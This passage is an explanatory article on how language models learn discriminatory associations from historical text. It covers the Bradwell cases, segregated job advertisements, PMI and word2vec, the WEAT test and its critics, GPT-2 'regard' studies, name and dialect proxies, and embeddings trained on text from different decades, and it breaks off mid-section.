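# How language models learn discrimination from the historical record

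## What is historical injustice in training data?

Historical injustice is the unjust treatment of a group in the past, by law or custom, together with the effects that outlast it. A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from very large collections of existing writing. Much of that writing comes from societies that treated women, racial minorities and other groups unjustly, and a model can pick up the resulting patterns without anyone intending to teach them. The legal profession in the United States is a well-documented example of historical injustice.

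In 1869 Myra Bradwell of Chicago applied for a licence to practise law in Illinois. She had read law with her husband, published a legal newspaper, and passed the examination. According to *Illinois Supreme Court history* (Lupton, 2024), nobody questioned her credentials. The Illinois Supreme Court refused her, at first because a married woman could not bind herself by contract. When she contested that, the judges refused her because she was a woman. They reasoned that the legislature had never meant to admit women, since people at the time took it as "an almost axiomatic truth" that making and applying the laws belonged to men.

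Bradwell appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court and lost there too, in April 1873 (Mosvick, 2020, *Bradwell v. Illinois*). In the Court's official report, *Bradwell v. The State*, Justice Samuel Miller's majority opinion held that the Fourteenth Amendment did not protect a right to practise law. Justice Joseph Bradley wrote a concurrence reaching the same result on other grounds. He wrote that women's "natural and proper timidity and delicacy" made them unfit for many occupations, and that their "paramount destiny and mission" was to be wives and mothers.

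Illinois had already opened the profession to women by then, through an 1872 act for which Bradwell had lobbied, so Bradley's words entered the law reports after the rule he was defending had ended. The rule's effects lasted much longer. Women made up less than 4 percent of American lawyers in 1960 and 38 percent in 2018, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *More Than 1 in 3 Lawyers Are Women* (2018). In 2018, women lawyers were 42 years old on average and men were 50, which fits a profession that women entered in large numbers only late. The gap began with the old legal bar, though the bar cannot account for all of it.

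### From the courtroom to the corpus

Newspapers, novels and job notices recorded the exclusion in different ways. In 1895 the Evening Post, a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted American census figures on women's work under the title *Rate of Woman's "Industrial Emancipation"*. It listed 5 women lawyers for 1870 and 208 for 1890. *US Census Bureau Daily Feature for March 14* gives a total of 89,600 lawyers for 1890, so about one in 430 was a woman.

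The same barrier appears in fiction. Wilkie Collins's novel *The Law and the Lady* ran in the American magazine *Harper's Weekly* from October 1874 to March 1875 (Wilkie Collins Society, 2025). Its heroine, Valeria, reinvestigates a murder charge against her husband, but only unofficially, as a "lawyer in petticoats", because British women could not practise law until the twentieth century. Siemann (2012), in *Appellate Lawyers in Petticoats*, points out that Valeria keeps calling herself "only a woman" while she outmanoeuvres the trial lawyers.

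Job advertisements still sorted work by sex long after the legal profession had opened to women. The *Pittsburgh Press* carried 248,000 help-wanted advertisements in 1969, most of them in columns for men, women or both. On a Sunday in January 1970, one employment agency offered accountants $10,000 in the men's column and $6,000 in the women's. The pay listed for academic instructors was $13,000 in both. These figures appear in a 1973 ruling in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order against the columns.

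These texts become training material when someone adds them to a corpus, the body of text on which developers train a model. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. It includes 6.7 million American court cases and every English-language Project Gutenberg e-book marked as public domain, including *The Law and the Lady*. Many of the cases come from Harvard's Caselaw Access Project, which, according to *GoldCoin* (2024), covers all officially published state and federal case law up to 2020. That includes both Bradwell rulings and the Pittsburgh decision. The appendix to the Pittsburgh decision reprints the agency's two price lists, so the archive contains the notices even though the court ruled against the practice.

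Newspapers enter training data in a similar way. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including some 100 billion words from digitised American newspapers, as well as text from New Zealand newspapers. At the extreme, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used only text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98 percent of it from books in Harvard's library.

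Most developers rely on the web instead, and they have reasons to want newer text. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) mentions a strong desire for recent books, because historical ones can reflect cultural contexts "vastly different from today's world". But the web also contains old material, sometimes labeled less accurately than in the archive. Hanover College's history department hosts a long extract from Bradley's concurrence under the title *Opinion for the Supreme Court Majority in Bradwell v. Illinois*, although the majority never adopted the concurrence.

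### Opinion, report and silence

This record contains both prejudiced opinion and accurate reports of unequal conditions. Bradley's concurrence is prejudiced opinion, because he attributes a character and a destiny to all women and draws a legal conclusion from them. The census item in the *Evening Post* is an accurate report, and an encouraging one, since it shows that women's professional employment rose by over 237 percent between 1870 and 1890, compared with 126 percent for men. Yet a reader who knew about lawyers only from those counts would expect any given lawyer to be a man, and around 1890 would nearly always be right.

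The record also has gaps. The official report says that Bradwell argued earnestly and ably for her right to a licence in a printed filing, but it prints none of her argument, though it includes extracts from the Illinois court's answer. It gives several pages to the argument that a man, Senator Matthew Carpenter, made for her in Washington. Chief Justice Salmon Chase cast the only vote in her favour, but he wrote no opinion explaining his dissent. Bradwell at least owned a newspaper where she could publish her views. Women who could not become lawyers or judges wrote no judgments, so archives of case law lack the ones they would have written.

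A developer who wants to act on the record faces a different problem in each case. The developer can delete Bradley's opinion or leave it beside Carpenter's earlier argument that the profession is open to every citizen. Deleting the census figures would falsify history. Where the record is silent, someone has to find other text or write it. The Pittsburgh notices cannot be sorted into any one of these cases, because they accurately report what employers offered and also helped employers keep men's and women's jobs apart.

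### What pretraining and post-training do

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. At the start of training, its predictions are useless. They improve during pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in text from the corpus. After the model makes predictions, a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text gives the model grammar, facts and style. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models of 7 billion parameters each, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The publicly documented 2025 models listed by Langlais and colleagues used 14 to 36 trillion.

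Suppose the text is Bradley's sentence about timidity, which ends with the claim that women are unfit for "many of the occupations of civil life". After "civil", the model scores better the more probability it puts on "life". The score doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true, whether the law Bradley defended still stands, or whether he spoke for the court.

In supervised learning, people label each example with the right answer, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Pretraining needs no such labels, so researchers have called it unsupervised. Many now prefer "self-supervised", because the text itself provides the right answer, which is the next token. A model can therefore learn to link "lawyer" with "he" without anyone approving the link.

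After pretraining, developers train the model further on example answers, on ratings from people or other AI systems, or on rewards for completing tasks. This post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Unlike pretraining, it involves judging the model's output, so developers can reward an answer that avoids a stereotype. The underlying association may remain even if the answers change.

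### Historical bias and representation bias

The usual definition of historical bias comes from *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), which lists it among seven sources of harm in machine learning. It arises "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled", because the state of the world, past or present, can lead a model to harmful outcomes. The paper gives the example of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words in a model. Words that people use in similar contexts have similar lists. Embeddings made from large bodies of ordinary text place "nurse" near words for women and "engineer" near words for men. The text was recorded accurately, and it reflects a division of labour and the beliefs that went with it.

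Representation bias is error that arises because some groups or kinds of text are missing from the corpus or too rare in it. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures that researchers use to train image recognition. About 45 percent of the pictures came from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India. A classifier trained on them did markedly worse at recognising a bridegroom when the picture came from Pakistan or India. Adding pictures from those countries would be the obvious remedy, but adding text from the same unjust world would not remedy historical bias.

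*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two faults that a language model can have at once. The model may encode negative attitudes towards a marginalised group, and it may serve members of that group less well because its training data contain too little of their language. For example, it may caricature their dialect.

Historical bias and representation bias are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, and Suresh and Guttag accept that their categories overlap. Bradwell's unprinted argument looks like a problem of representation because the text is missing, but it is missing partly because of the order that excluded her. Identifying historical bias also requires a value judgement, since someone has to decide which outcomes are harmful, so word counts alone cannot establish it. An earlier version of the framework,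 *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), states this more directly, calling historical bias "a normative concern with the state of the world".

A further distinction is between inherited bias and bias added by design. Inherited bias matches a pattern already present in the corpus. Bias added by design comes, intentionally or not, from developers' choices, such as how they filter text, what objective they train for, how they compress a model or how they pick its outputs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of both. Stereotyped and subtly slanted language in pretraining text is a source of inherited bias. Filters meant to select high-quality text can add bias by favouring what outsiders write about a group over what its members write, and post-training can lead a model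 to make all members of a group sound alike. Complaints about "model bias" often don't distinguish the two, and the problem may also come from how people set the task or use the system, as *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes, citing Suresh and Guttag.

### Association and discrimination

Bradley's remark about timidity is a stereotype in a text. From many such texts, a model acquires a learned association, a tendency to give some words a higher probability when they appear with certain others. After "the lawyer said that", for example, it might give "he" a higher probability than "she". Discrimination happens to a person. The Pittsburgh ordinance made it unlawful for an employer "to refuse to hire any person or otherwise discriminate against any person" because of sex, and addressed discriminatory advertisements in a separate clause.

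Stereotyping and discrimination can each occur without the other. Bradwell would have lost her case even without Bradley's concurrence, because Miller's majority opinion kept her out of the profession on separate grounds and did not discuss women's nature. Similarly, a model can write a hundred stories about male lawyers without denying anyone a job. A screening system can rate women lower even if it never produces an offensive sentence.

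The stories can still do harm. Suresh and Guttag adopt a distinction between allocative harm, which withholds opportunities or resources from people, and representational harm, which stigmatises or stereotypes them. Their 2019 version gives the example of a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when users look up African American names. Suresh and Guttag count the repeated stereotype as a representational harm even if no lender sees the advertisements. If the advertisements lead a lender to turn down Black applicants, the harm is also allocative.

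Some associations are harmless in one use but do considerable harm in another. If a model helping a historian treats an unnamed American lawyer from 1890 as a man, it will be wrong about once in 430 cases. The same association would be unjust if it lowered a woman's score in a law firm's recruitment software today. To find out whether it does, someone has to give the software matched applications from men and women and compare the scores, because finding the association in the model doesn't show that it affects them.

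## How does a model learn an unjust pattern that nobody labelled?

A language model learns to link "lawyer" with "he" in the same way it learns to link "Paris" with "France", and the arithmetic involved is fairly simple.

### One prediction and its correction

Before training starts, a program called a tokeniser cuts the corpus into tokens. A common word such as "nurse" usually becomes one token, while a rare surname may become three or four. The model stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each token in its vocabulary. This vector is called the token's embedding, and its numbers are random at first. To predict the next token, the model combines the embeddings of the tokens so far, layer by layer, into a single vector that represents the context. It then compares this context vector with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The better the match, the higher the probability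 it gives that token.

Suppose a model is being trained on the sentence "The nurse said that she was tired." After "that", it gives "he" a probability of 0.5 and "she" 0.3. The next word is "she", so the training procedure moves the output vector for "she" towards the context vector in proportion to 0.7, the difference between 1 and the 0.3 it was given. It moves every other token's vector away in proportion to the probability the model gave that token, which for "he" is 0.5. It also adjusts the embedding of "nurse" and the weights in the layers between, so that the same context will point a little more towards "she" next time.

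A single correction is tiny, and the next nurse in the corpus may be a man. But the corrections cancel out only when the model's probabilities match the text. If "she" follows in 80 percent of these contexts, the corrections will on average raise the probability of "she" in a model that gives it 60 percent and lower it in one that gives it 90 percent.

When tokens appear in the same contexts, training moves their vectors towards the same context vectors, so they become similar. This is how "nurse" and "midwife" end up close together even though nobody labelled the two jobs as related. The same happens to words for groups of people. If the sentences about women in a corpus are mostly about homes and children, much of what the model associates with "woman" will be about homes and children.

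The model makes one such prediction for every token in a passage after the first, so a corpus of a trillion tokens supplies about a trillion corrections. Some of the words it has to predict are judgements, such as Bradley's "timidity", which a model will predict better if it takes into account that the sentence is about women. It also has to predict wages. In the Pittsburgh price lists, the pay that follows "accountant" depends on the column, so a model will predict it better if it uses the column headings.

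### Pointwise mutual information

Common words turn up near everything, so a raw count of how often two words meet says little about whether they belong together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the count with what chance would produce:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x, y) is the share of passages that contain both words, and P(x) and P(y) are the shares that contain each word. If the words occur independently, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. A PMI of 1 bit means that the words appear together twice as often as they would by chance, and a PMI of −1 bit means half as often.

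If 200 of the 10,000 passages in a corpus contain "nurse", then by chance alone the word should occur in 2 percent of the passages that contain any given other word.

| Word | Passages with the word | Also containing "nurse", by chance | Also containing "nurse", in fact | PMI with "nurse" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| she | 2,000 | 40 | 120 | about +1.58 bits |
| he | 3,000 | 60 | 20 | about −1.58 bits |

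"Nurse" appears with "she" three times as often as chance predicts, and with "he" a third as often. The raw counts, 120 and 20, differ by a factor of six, but they understate the contrast because "he" is more common in this corpus and had more chances to appear with "nurse". "Nurse" occurs in 6 percent of the passages with "she" and 0.67 percent of those with "he". That is a factor of nine, or a difference of about 3.17 bits between the two PMI values. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) bases its measure of how gendered a word is on this difference.

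The table would look the same whether the passages were hospital staff lists, romantic novels or essays on women's natural gift for nursing, and it might look the same even if some of them were protests. Harald Korneliussen made this point in a comment on *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a 2016 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that a text ranting about the association between men and programming would probably strengthen that association in an embedding, since it puts the words side by side. A language model that processes whole sentences can in principle learn to distinguish a denunciation from an endorsement, which a table of counts cannot do.

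### From counts to embeddings

PMI matters here because a popular way of making embeddings computes it. Levy and Goldberg proved this in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) for skip-gram with negative sampling, the training method in the widely used word2vec software. The method collects pairs of a word and one of its neighbours from unannotated text. For every real pair, it also draws some number k of random pairs. Each word has one vector for its role as a word and another for its role as a neighbour. Training adjusts these vectors so that the dot product of the two vectors in a pair is high for real pairs and low for random ones.

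The counts in the table show why the dot product equals PMI when k = 1. "Nurse" and "she" appear together 120 times as a real pair and about 40 times as a random one, so the best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is 120 out of 160, or 75 percent. For "nurse" and "he" it is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent. The method converts a dot product x into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−x), which gives 75 percent when x is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. This is the PMI of "nurse" and "she" in natural units instead of bits. For "he" the dot product is −1.10.

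The best dot product for any pair is its PMI minus log k. With k = 5, both values in the example fall by 1.61, so the gap between them doesn't change. If someone wrote the PMI of every pair in a table, with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour, multiplying the two sets of vectors together would reproduce that table with log k subtracted from every entry. Mathematicians call this factorising a matrix. Levy and Goldberg call it implicit because the software never builds the table.

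The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every entry. Real embeddings are much shorter, so they can only approximate the entries, and the method gives more weight to accuracy on frequent pairs. When Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia, vectors of 1,000 numbers still missed the best possible value of the training objective by 6 to 7.4 percent.

The same paper points out that two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, the logarithm of zero. To avoid this, researchers often replace all negative values in the PMI table with zero, reasoning that people easily associate "Canada" with "snow" but find it hard to think of negative associations such as "Canada" and "desert". This works well for judging how similar words are, but in the nursing example it would keep the link between "nurse" and "she" and erase the evidence that "nurse" appears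 with "he" less often than chance would predict. It would also discard the information in pairs that never occur together, such as "judge" and "she" in an archive with no women judges.

Levy and Goldberg's proof about word2vec doesn't carry over to present-day language models, which give a word different internal vectors in different sentences and use word order and long stretches of text. There is still good evidence that simple co-occurrence shapes what these models store. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observed that words for closely related concepts, such as "tree" and "plant", occur together more often than words for distant ones. From this they worked out that embeddings should separate a family of concepts by the broadest division first, such as plants from animals, and then by finer ones, such as birds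 from fish. They found this arrangement in word2vec embeddings and also in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) did something similar for time and place. How often two months occur together depends on how far apart they are in the year. The paper proves that embeddings trained on such text should arrange the months in a circle, and the same circle appears inside large language models. The paper also cites earlier findings that language models learn pairwise statistics of this kind before more complicated ones.

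Neither paper tested whether social groups behave like months and birds, but the mathematics does not depend on the category being harmless. Nava and Wyart describe related work in which an attribute such as gender governs which words occur together. The embeddings must then have the structure that makes "king" minus "man" plus "woman" give "queen". Co-occurrence may not be the only source of structure, however. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) asks when a model trained to predict the next token organises words by meaning without help from co-occurrence statistics.

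### The word embedding association test

The best-known demonstration that word embeddings absorb prejudice is *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). It borrowed its method from psychology's Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely a person links the two ideas.

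An embedding has no reaction time, so Caliskan and colleagues used the angle between vectors instead. The cosine of that angle is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A (say, pleasant words) and B (unpleasant words), the association score is:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

The word embedding association test (WEAT) then compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects:

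effect size = [ mean s over X − mean s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The largest possible value is 2. To check that a result isn't a fluke, the test reshuffles the target words between X and Y and calculates how often a random split gives a bigger difference.

Caliskan and colleagues downloaded a ready-made set of embeddings produced with GloVe, another method based on co-occurrence counts, from 840 billion tokens of web text in the Common Crawl archive. They also took their word lists from the psychological studies they wanted to replicate, which left them little room to choose words that would give the answer they expected. The table gives their main results.

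| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size in the embedding | Effect size in people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Names from a résumé experiment, same two groups | Pleasant, unpleasant (two different lists) | 1.50 and 1.28 | no such test |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 1.81 | 0.72 |
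| Mathematics, arts | Male terms, female terms | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Science, arts | Male terms, female terms | 1.24 | 1.47 |

The table shows that the direction was the same every time, but the sizes in the last two columns can't be compared. One column describes variation among words and the other variation among people, so 1.81 against 0.72 doesn't mean that the embedding was more prejudiced than the public.

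The résumé experiment, by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, used nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Those with European American names were 50 percent more likely to lead to an interview offer. Caliskan and colleagues found that the embedding placed the same names closer to pleasant words. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), treated closeness to pleasant words as a stand-in for an interview invitation. That goes too far, since no employer in the experiment consulted an embedding. The embedding result shows that ordinary web text contained an association favouring the same names that employers favoured.

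Caliskan and colleagues also compared the embedding with official statistics. Across 50 occupations, the association between an occupation's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with women's share of that occupation's American workforce in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census data was 0.84. The embedding had therefore learned accurate information about the labour market in the same way that it had learned to associate certain names with unpleasant words. In his 2016 blog post on the draft, Narayanan concluded that algorithms have no good way to tell a prejudice from a fact, or from a fact that reflects historical injustice.

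The post also made a stronger claim, that "bias is meaning", so removing bias from an embedding necessarily damages its representation of language. The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected in the comments that although "doctor" may correlate with "male", he found it hard to see gender as part of the word's definition. Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the draft, replied that the meaning of a term is exactly the expectations people have for its use. On her view, the link between "nurse" and "she" is part of what an English speaker knows about the word "nurse", whereas on Daumé's it is a fact about nurses, which a model could in principle lose and still understand the word. How a model learns doesn't settle the dispute, because a PMI table records associations between words without separating definitions from facts.

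### How far the test can be trusted

WEAT quickly became the standard test, but Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that it systematically overestimates bias. One of their objections concerns word frequency. WEAT uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector, but in these embeddings length depends on how common the word is. They proved that even if a word is equally associated with two attribute words, WEAT will show a bias unless both attribute words are equally common in the corpus. "Man" and "woman" have roughly similar frequencies, so the problem is small for gender. The tests on racial names rely on lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, which may not be equally common.

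They also showed that the choice of words can decide the result. With one word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however slight the difference. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", and as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results were statistically significant. Caliskan and colleagues used between 8 and 32 words in each of the sets for names and gender, taken from other people's studies, so single-word sets don't explain their findings. Still, an effect size near 2 doesn't necessarily mean the difference is large.

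Replications have supported the gender results better than the racial ones. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, trained embeddings on the English Wikipedia with several methods and ran the same tests. Male names were more closely associated with careers and female names with family in every method that covered the names, with effect sizes from 1.75 to 1.83. The three tests on European American and African American names gave effect sizes from 1.16 to 1.40 with GloVe, the method that Caliskan and colleagues had used. With two other methods, CBOW (which is related to skip-gram) and fastText, the effects were slightly negative and not significant. The text was identical, so the difference must come from how each method turns text into vectors.

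Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, found a weakness in the gender test as well. They used GloVe embeddings of Wikipedia and news text with much longer lists of attribute words. Male names were again closer to work and female names to family, but when they replaced the original names with a large list of baby names, only minor differences remained. The evidence from occupations was stronger. Across 62 of them, the embedding's gender associations correlated at 0.57 with British employment figures. "Secretary" was among the ten most male occupations, perhaps because news reports often mention secretaries of state, in which case the embedding reflected the text accurately but not the gender of most office secretaries.

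A simple embedding can be faithful to its corpus for most words and still exaggerate the gender associations of stereotyped ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who had argued that WEAT exaggerates bias, used their own measure to compare embeddings with the text they were trained on, the English Wikipedia. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the embedding was on average no more gendered than the text. For 68 stereotyped words, the average rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding, and "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values mean female. They attributed this to shared neighbours. "Nurse" can move towards "she" because the two words appear together, and also because both often appear with the same other words. Short vectors can't reproduce every co-occurrence count exactly, which lets this second kind of similarity pull words closer than the counts alone would justify.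 The comparison involves some estimated constants, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the change.

### From word vectors to sentences

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) looked for the same patterns in generated text rather than in embeddings, in what they described as the first systematic study of its kind. They mainly studied GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, which had been trained only to predict the next token. They gave it sentence openings to complete, such as "The woman worked as" or "The gay person was known for". There were ten templates, five about occupations and five about respect, and each came in six versions: man, woman, Black, White, gay and straight.

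Some continuations were bluntly stereotyped. The White man worked as "a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor" and eventually president of the United States, while the Black man worked as a pimp for 15 years. In another pair, the man sold cars and the woman was a prostitute. The model generated these sentences token by token, choosing words that its training had made probable after each opening, rather than copying sentences that someone had written for it.

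Existing software for judging the tone of a text did not detect the pattern. Two popular programs rated a sentence about someone working as a pimp as neutral. Sheng and colleagues therefore defined "regard", meaning how a sentence makes the reader think of the person it describes. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" is cheerful in tone but scores low on regard. Three people rated each of 360 sentences, with the group replaced by "XYZ" so that it could not influence the raters. The researchers dropped the unclear cases, trained a classifier on 212 of the remaining 302 sentences, and applied it to 500 continuations for each group in each context.

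In the sentences about occupations, GPT-2 gave more negative continuations for Black people, women and gay people than for White people, men and straight people. In the sentences about respect, it gave more negative continuations for Black people, gay people and men. The change for men illustrates that a corpus contains more than one stereotype about each group, and that the wording of the prompt affects which one the model reproduces.

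The evidence has limits. The classifier was right about 79 percent of the time on a test set of only 30 sentences. Sheng and colleagues also didn't compare GPT-2's output with its training text, so their results don't establish whether the model copied the stereotypes at their original strength or exaggerated them. A second model, which Google had trained on a different corpus, was less biased overall, but it also had a different design, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the corpus. The experiment is still historically important because it connected bias in embeddings to bias in generated text. The statistics that place "nurse" near "she" in an embedding also guide the choice of each next word, and a series of these choices can produce a sentence that insults someone.

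### Patterns without group words

Sheng and colleagues named the group in every prompt, but Caliskan and colleagues used no word for race in their name tests. They used lists of names from the résumé experiment, including Brad, Emily, Darnell and Lakisha, and found associations with pleasant or unpleasant words from the names alone. A name is a proxy because it signals membership of a group without stating it. The model learns a name's vector as it learns any other, from the words that appear near it in text. If people with that name lived under the same unequal conditions as the rest of their group, and writers described them in the same terms, the name takes on the group's associations.

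This is why deleting the words for a group doesn't delete the pattern. Suppose the name Emily occurs in 100 of the 10,000 passages, and "nurse" occurs in 6 of those, the same 6 percent as for "she". We would expect 2 by chance, so the PMI of "nurse" and "Emily" is about +1.58 bits. If Greg occurs in 150 passages and "nurse" occurs in just 1 of those, where we would expect 3 by chance, the PMI is about −1.58 bits. Removing every "she" and "he" from the passages changes neither value. Emily will also share neighbouring words with other women's names, so a model can still group the names by sex in a corpus with no pronouns.

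Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, and with them the direct evidence that June is close to July. The months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size. Many other words, such as "snow", vary with the time of year, and together they carry enough information to put the months back in order. The paper proves that this robustness follows whenever a hidden variable influences how a large number of words occur together. Race and sex look like hidden variables of this type, because they influenced where people lived, what work they did and how newspapers wrote about them. The study did not test that extension, but it would be surprising if segregation had not left traces across the vocabulary as the seasons do.

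Places can act as proxies in a similar way. Earlier research had shown that a simple formula can recover the latitude and longitude of cities from a language model's internal vectors, and Karkada and colleagues set out to explain why. Nearby cities tend to be mentioned together in text, which is enough for a model to learn their locations without being given a map. A model that can do this for cities can plausibly do something similar for well-documented neighbourhoods. Where law or custom confined a group to certain streets, an address is good evidence of who lived there.

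Dialect is harder to remove from a text than a name because it runs throughout. Spellings and verb forms typical of African American English are tokens or short sequences of tokens, and a model learns which words usually appear near them and what people say about those who use them. When a user writes in the dialect, those associations can affect the model's response even if nobody has mentioned race.

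Developers ran into the problem with names when they built software on embeddings. *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a post on the blog of ConceptNet, a project that collects common-sense knowledge, described a program that used word vectors to decide whether a text is negative. The vectors marked as bad, among other things, given names that don't usually belong to white Americans. It is less clear how much of the discrimination in other software comes from embeddings. In *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics*, Ferrer, Such and Criado (2019) asked whether embeddings link particular ethnic groups to crime in a way that could account for the skewed search advertisements about criminal records mentioned earlier, but they left the question for future research.

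Names are also imprecise proxies because they carry information about age as well as race and sex. Caliskan and colleagues found that names typical of young people were closer to pleasant words than names typical of old people were, with an effect size of 1.21. They also had to drop some African American names from their tests because the names were too rare in 840 billion tokens of web text. Rarity itself can make a name appear to have negative associations. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) measured associations with Black names in social media posts from different American metropolitan areas. The scores correlated closely with other measures of racial hostility in those areas, but only because of how frequently the names appeared. A low score for "Lakisha" may therefore partly reflect how seldom people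 wrote about women with that name, as well as what they wrote.

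## Do models trained on text from different periods learn different prejudices?

Caliskan and colleagues compared one embedding of web text with employment figures for 2015. If the embedding took its associations from the text, an embedding made from books of the 1910s ought to reflect the jobs that men and women held then. Several groups have tested this by training models on text from different periods. Old and new text differ in much besides their prejudices, which weakens these comparisons. Other researchers have therefore altered part of a corpus, retrained the model and measured the difference, but they used modern text.

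### Embeddings for nine decades

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, worked with nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Other researchers had trained them on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English, using the skip-gram method that Levy and Goldberg connected with PMI. Garg and colleagues averaged the vectors of words for women, such as "she" and "her", into one vector, and did the same for men. They then measured how far a word w, such as the name of an occupation, lies from each average:

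bias(w) = ‖w − v_men‖ − ‖w − v_women‖

The result is positive when the word is closer to the women's vector and zero when it is equally close to both. The paper's main measure, the relative norm difference, is the average result over a list of words.

The researchers compared these values with women's share of each occupation in the American census. They converted each share p into log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when women hold half the jobs and about −2 when they hold 12 percent. In an embedding of Google News articles, the converted shares for 2015 accounted for 46 percent of the variation in bias between occupations (r² = 0.46).

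In the embeddings for every decade, an occupation's bias correlated significantly with women's share of its workforce, and the relation between the two hardly changed. A bias of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12 percent female whether the text came from the 1910s or the 1990s. From the 1950s on, the average bias also moved towards zero as women entered these occupations. This trend is weaker evidence than the correlation within each decade, because any two quantities that rose steadily over the same period would correlate. The comparison within each decade avoids this problem because it compares many occupations in text from the same years.

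An embedding that matches the census could be reflecting facts about employment rather than prejudice, so Garg and colleagues also used ratings from people recruited online, who had scored how stereotypically male or female various occupations are. The Google News embedding matched these stereotypes more closely than it matched actual employment. The stereotype scores accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the embedding, compared with 41 percent for employment shares. When the researchers put both into one regression, only the stereotype scores remained significant.

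Ratings from the past are scarce. For gender, the best that Garg and colleagues could find came from studies in 1977 and 1990, in which people judged how typical various adjectives were of men or women. For 230 of these adjectives, the ratings correlated significantly with the biases in the embeddings for the 1970s and the 1990s. Across a larger list, the pattern of biases changed most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for intelligence, such as "logical", had been much closer to words for men but moved towards words for women, especially after the 1960s. Words for physical appearance showed no significant trend.

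The researchers represented each ethnic group with 20 surnames. In the early decades, the adjectives most closely associated with Asian surnames, compared with white surnames, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive", which belong to a later stereotype of Asian Americans. The overall pattern shifted in the 1960s, when a new law allowed more Asian immigration, and again in the 1980s. The ranking of any single word is less reliable. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most closely associated with women in 1920 and outside the top 100 in 1990, yet in the Google News embedding it is more closely associated with women than "emotional" is.

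Garg and colleagues left out Black Americans because the surname lists for Black and white Americans were almost identical. The study therefore has no results for the main targets of American segregation laws.

The consistency across nine decades makes it unlikely that these associations are an accident of the method. But books from the 1910s and the 1990s also differ in subject, style and authorship, all of which affect the embeddings. Books printed in 1910 also may not reflect what most people thought at the time. Garg and colleagues say they aim to explore such changes rather than establish what caused them.

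### Bestselling novels

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, studied generated sentences instead of word vectors. They collected 593 novels, mostly from the *Publishers Weekly* bestseller lists for 1950 to 2019, and sorted them by decade, with 64 to 97 books in each. They then used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B separately on each decade's novels, producing 21 versions.

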